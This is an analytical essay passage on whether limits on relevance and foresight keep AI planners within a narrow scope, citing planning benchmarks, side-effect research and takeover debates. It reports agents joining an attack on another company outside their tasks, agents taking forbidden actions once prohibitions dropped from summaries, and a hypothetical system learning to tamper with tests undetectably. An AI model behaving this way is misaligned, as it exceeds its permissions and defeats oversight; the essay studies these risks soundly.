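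Renaming hurt the newer models less than the older ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer tasks, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it often identified four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never identified the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group of four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why it did so well.

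The scores are weaker evidence of a language model's ability to judge relevance than of its ability to plan, because competition tasks usually contain little that a planner can ignore. Even Allen and colleagues' complete filter removed only about 6 per cent of the actions from such tasks. A model could do well on them and still fail to find the few relevant facts in a description full of irrelevant ones.

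### Longer runs or better heuristics?

A planner can improve by searching for longer or by using a better heuristic to choose where to search. The arithmetic at the start of this section limits what longer searches can achieve, whereas a better heuristic can avoid most of the search.

Corrêa and colleagues' data can't fully separate the effect of what a model has learned from the effect of how long it runs. GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard tasks, and GPT-5, which came out four months later, solved 205. The researchers attribute the jump to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, but GPT-5 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4.1 doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on renamed tasks than on standard ones and still solved fewer, but the renamed tasks were harder for it, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless. Separating the effects would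 require testing one model with several different limits on its reasoning, and several models with the same limit.

The data do suggest that Gemini wasn't searching blindly. It could write at most 65,536 ($2^{16}$) tokens of reasoning per task. At one token per state, that is enough to list every state of a world with 16 yes-or-no facts, but the larger tasks had many thousands of such facts. A token can stand for more than one step of thought, but not for enough to close that gap. The written reasoning shows that in the block-stacking tasks, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This moves each block at most twice and needs almost no search, though the plan may be longer than necessary. With a strategy like that, the model can use a longer run to write out a longer plan without the computation growing exponentially.

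*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found something similar when the aim was a short plan. Gemini 3 received block-stacking tasks and the same tasks disguised as abstract puzzles about rewriting graphs. Its plans were often as short as possible or nearly so. Conventional planners hit a "hard wall" when the number of states became too large, while the language models became unreliable over a range of sizes. However, the language models don't guarantee the shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues still see a decisive advantage for conventional planners when one is required.

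The comparison with conventional planners doesn't hold computing power equal either. Those planners typically solve a task within seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test the conventional planners on that much hardware. If the planners' search doubles with each extra fact, a thousand times more computing power would let them handle only about ten more facts.

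A cleaner way to measure heuristics is to have a language model write one as code, which a conventional planner then uses to guide its search. The researcher can count the states the planner examines, which doesn't depend on the machine's speed. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) did this for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The written heuristics had their clearest advantage over a standard one in a rover domain and did worse in two others, although the comparison took the best result from five models and three search methods for each problem. With the standard heuristic, an established planner called PANDA examined a median of 1,073 states on the problems it solved. The medians were 4,686 with heuristics by Gemini 3 Flash and 6,599 with heuristics by Claude Opus 4.6. These medians don't measure how much better or worse the guidance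 was, because the written heuristics ran in a different planner that counts states differently.

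## Do shortcuts keep an AI planner within a narrow scope?

However good its heuristics are, a planner considers only a small part of what it knows. This may seem reassuring, because a system that ignores most of the world might be unable to interfere with most of it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. No planner can consider everything that might be relevant.
2. So it has to leave most of the world out of its reasoning.
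3. It can steer only what it reasons about.
4. So it acts within a narrow scope and leaves everything else alone.

The theorems support the opening claim if relevance has to be determined exactly, and any planner that must finish in time will leave out a great deal. But the few facts it considers can come from many different areas, and its actions can still affect things it ignored.

### How far ahead is it useful to plan?

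The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about time instead of relevance in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They point out that forecasts of complex systems get worse the further ahead they reach, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. Weather forecasters, for example, gain most from heavy computation when they look days or weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a large advantage in work such as engineering, where people can judge each product on its merits, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country.

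They add that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. A learner gets through 100 steps in about 37 per cent of attempts, but through 1,000 steps in only about one attempt in 23,000, so it rarely finds out what success requires.

Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build an AI system that plans over years, but they argue that it would have little advantage over people helped by short-term AI systems. They don't conclude that such a planner would stay local, and it can do widespread damage even if it doesn't outcompete those people.

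Some of their evidence is also weak. In Swedish army tests, men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors. Barak and Edelman take this to suggest that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive skill. Commenters on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* objected that such scores measure only some of the abilities a company leader needs. One cited another study of the Swedish data, in which leaders with higher scores ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect was modest.

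In another reply, Vanessa Kosoy argued that wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time instead of being lost in random fluctuations. A planner that can't predict the economy in twenty years can still expect money and computers to be useful then, so it can prepare for a distant goal without a detailed forecast. Short plans can also have wide effects. Another commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long plans would use short ones, such as breaking into computer networks.

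### Few facts, from anywhere

A planner that can consider only a limited number of facts can still draw them from any subject. If it knows a million facts and has time to consider 20, it can choose them in about $4 \times 10^{101}$ ways, and very few of these selections stay within one subject.

Some plans with wide effects also need very few facts. If a maintenance program knows which valve feeds a town's water supply, it can cut off the whole town with one action.

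The limit also applies to each decision rather than to the whole plan. A planner that considers 20 facts at a time and chooses new ones at each of 1,000 steps can use up to 20,000 facts. The traveller outside King's Cross could cross Europe by thinking only about the next train at each station.

A filter guided by the goal keeps any fact that serves that goal, whatever subject the fact belongs to. In Allen and colleagues' Minecraft example, a planner whose goal is an axe can ignore everything about baking. If the goal is a cake, the same filter keeps the food and drops the axe. Selecting facts without regard to subject makes the filter useful, because people too sometimes need a fact from a distant subject.

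### Who sets the boundary?

A designer can set a boundary that the planner can't cross. A chess program that represents only positions on a board will never make plans about bank accounts, however long it runs.

*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) combines a boundary of this kind with a filter that depends on the goal. The designers first decide which objects and relationships a self-driving car could ever have beliefs about. Within that range, a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is relevant if omitting any part of it would make the car do worse at its goals.

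A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to detect whether anybody wants to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. The number of pedestrians doesn't matter for braking either. It does matter if the car is also meant to save time, because a large group may take so long to cross that a detour is quicker. Adding a goal therefore changes what the car takes into account, but only within the range its designers chose.

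A learned filter is a much weaker boundary. The PLOI planner adds more objects whenever it can't find a plan, so its learned scores never exclude anything permanently. Any filter confines the planner only if it can't be overruled, and in that case some tasks will fail because the filter excluded a fact they needed.

Language models have hardly any outer boundary of this kind. Their training text covers almost everything people write about, and an agent with a search tool can look up information it lacks.

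### Breaking what the model leaves out

A planner can affect things it ignores, so ignoring them doesn't ensure that it stays within a narrow scope. For example, Allen and colleagues' pruning algorithm can keep an action while deleting some of its effects from the model. A planner that takes the action can still cause those effects.

Suppose a box is at the door, and an unbroken lamp is standing on the floor between the door and the desk. A robot's goal is for the box to be at the desk.

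| Action | Precondition | Effects in the full model | Effects after pruning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box straight across | box at door | box at desk, lamp broken | box at desk | 2 |
| Push the box round the edge | box at door | box at desk | box at desk | 3 |
| Mend the lamp | lamp broken | lamp whole | (action removed) | 2 |

The algorithm keeps both ways of pushing the box, because each achieves the goal. It then keeps only the effects that concern the goal or the preconditions of the remaining actions. The lamp appears in neither, so the algorithm removes the effect "lamp broken" and the action of mending the lamp. The robot takes the easier route and breaks the lamp. In its model the lamp is still whole, because that was true at the start and no remaining action changes it. The program can simplify the model further by removing the lamp altogether.

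The algorithm is working correctly, since its guarantees cover only the stated goal. A planner with the full model would choose the same route, because it is more efficient and the goal doesn't mention the lamp, so pruning isn't the original cause of the damage. But pruning does hide the damage. Anyone checking the plan would need the full model to see that it breaks the lamp, because the pruned model contains no sign of this.

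The filter protects only what the goal mentions or the plan needs. If the designer adds "lamp whole" to the goal, the lamp becomes relevant and the model still includes its breaking. The robot then goes round the edge at a cost of 3, because breaking the lamp and mending it would cost 4.

Dennett's robot R1 also overlooked a side effect, but the bomb on its wagon destroyed the battery R1 was trying to save. A better planner would have avoided that to achieve its own goal, whereas the robot with the box has no such reason to avoid the lamp.

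### Negative side effects

Researchers call damage of this kind a negative side effect, and Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as a problem for AI safety in 2016. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) summarises the idea as designers leaving out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes such gaps as inevitable in complex settings, whether people write the model or a machine learns it.

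*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The designers had included only what the robot needed for its task in its model. The paper proposes that a person make small changes to the surroundings so that the robot can do its task with less damage. In the lamp example, someone could put the lamp on a shelf. This works without enlarging the robot's model, but the person has to know what is at risk.

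Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when an incomplete objective leads to serious harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and a robot tries to increase only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective.

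One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but give the system only the first two as its objective. The value of the whole is the sum of the four scores, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each score starts at 5 and can't fall below zero:

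| | Start | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 5 | 7.1 |
| Quality of engagement | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of the two scores in the objective | 10 | 14.1 |
| Sum of all four | 20 | 14.1 |

The system improves what it measures by 41 per cent but makes the overall result 29 per cent worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected features can drop far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for the drop.

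The result depends on competition for resources. A robot that pushes a box in one room has no reason to damage lamps in another, but a planner that can use almost any resource may have reason to take them from almost anything. The theorem also concerns what the objective leaves out, which the planner's model may still include. A planner can represent a lamp perfectly and still break it because the lamp doesn't count towards its goal.

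One proposed remedy is to penalise the planner for changing things unnecessarily. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support this in theory, and also support letting people revise the objective as the world changes. But to avoid disturbing something, the planner has to keep track of it, even if it has no bearing on the task. This uses up some of the computation that the relevance filter saves, and someone still has to decide which of the countless possible changes matter to people.

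### Agents that leave their assigned tasks

AI agents on long tasks often replace their earlier steps with a summary, which acts as a relevance filter and can leave out a prohibition. In a newer experiment, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Missing Boundary*) gave five models ordinary work in a simulated environment, such as sorting email or preparing a software release. They varied how urgent the task was, whether the summary included what the agent was forbidden to do, and whether a forbidden action was possible. The models always had a permitted way to do the task.

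When the summary left out the prohibitions and a forbidden action was possible, the rate of unauthorised actions reached 55 per cent in six areas of work and 62 per cent in ten others. When the researchers restored the prohibitions in those ten areas, the rate fell to zero. In a separate comparison, the rate was 87 per cent when summaries omitted the prohibitions and zero when they included them.

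Ying and colleagues removed the prohibitions deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary summaries lose them. They also call the result a loss of control, although an agent that can no longer see an instruction isn't defying it. The experiment does show how a filter can keep everything an agent needs for a task, such as deleting messages, and still drop the prohibitions people need it to remember.

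Other agents have knowingly gone outside their tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on another company while recognising that this was not part of their assigned tasks, apparently to learn about a scoring system they had partly misunderstood. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

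These agents couldn't consider everything either, so relying on shortcuts evidently doesn't keep a system within its task. The other company became relevant because it seemed to bear on the score, much as food becomes relevant to a planner that wants a cake. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, so a mistake may have widened the scope of their actions here, and the attack doesn't show that they were good at judging relevance. The attack is also consistent with the intractability theorems, because the agents didn't need exact answers.

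### What would confine a planner?

The most dependable way to keep an agent within a narrow scope is to limit which actions it can take. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, no agent did anything unauthorised when no forbidden action was possible. This was true by definition, but it means that the limit works however well the agent judges relevance. It is hard to give an agent useful actions whose effects are all acceptable, because running a program or sending a message can affect almost anything.

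A fixed range of beliefs can confine what a planner does on purpose if the planner can't extend that range by learning new concepts or searching for information. It doesn't prevent side effects outside the range, so it works best with a limit on actions.

A short horizon can also help if it limits which results the planner cares about. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, trying to do so won't help it get the coffee. Limited foresight doesn't have the same effect, because a planner that looks only five steps ahead but wants a result in ten years can keep planning five more steps toward it.

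Training may also accidentally lengthen a system's horizon. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* imagines that developers find out weeks later that a system tampered with its test results, and then train it not to. The system may learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case, training has taught it to take into account what happens long after the task ends.

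A limit on how many facts a planner can consider together could confine it alone only if every plan with wide effects exceeded that limit and couldn't be split into smaller steps. This may be true of steering a national economy to an exact target, where thousands of prices and decisions interact. Running the town's water supply well also requires many facts, but a planner can cut off the supply by knowing about one valve.
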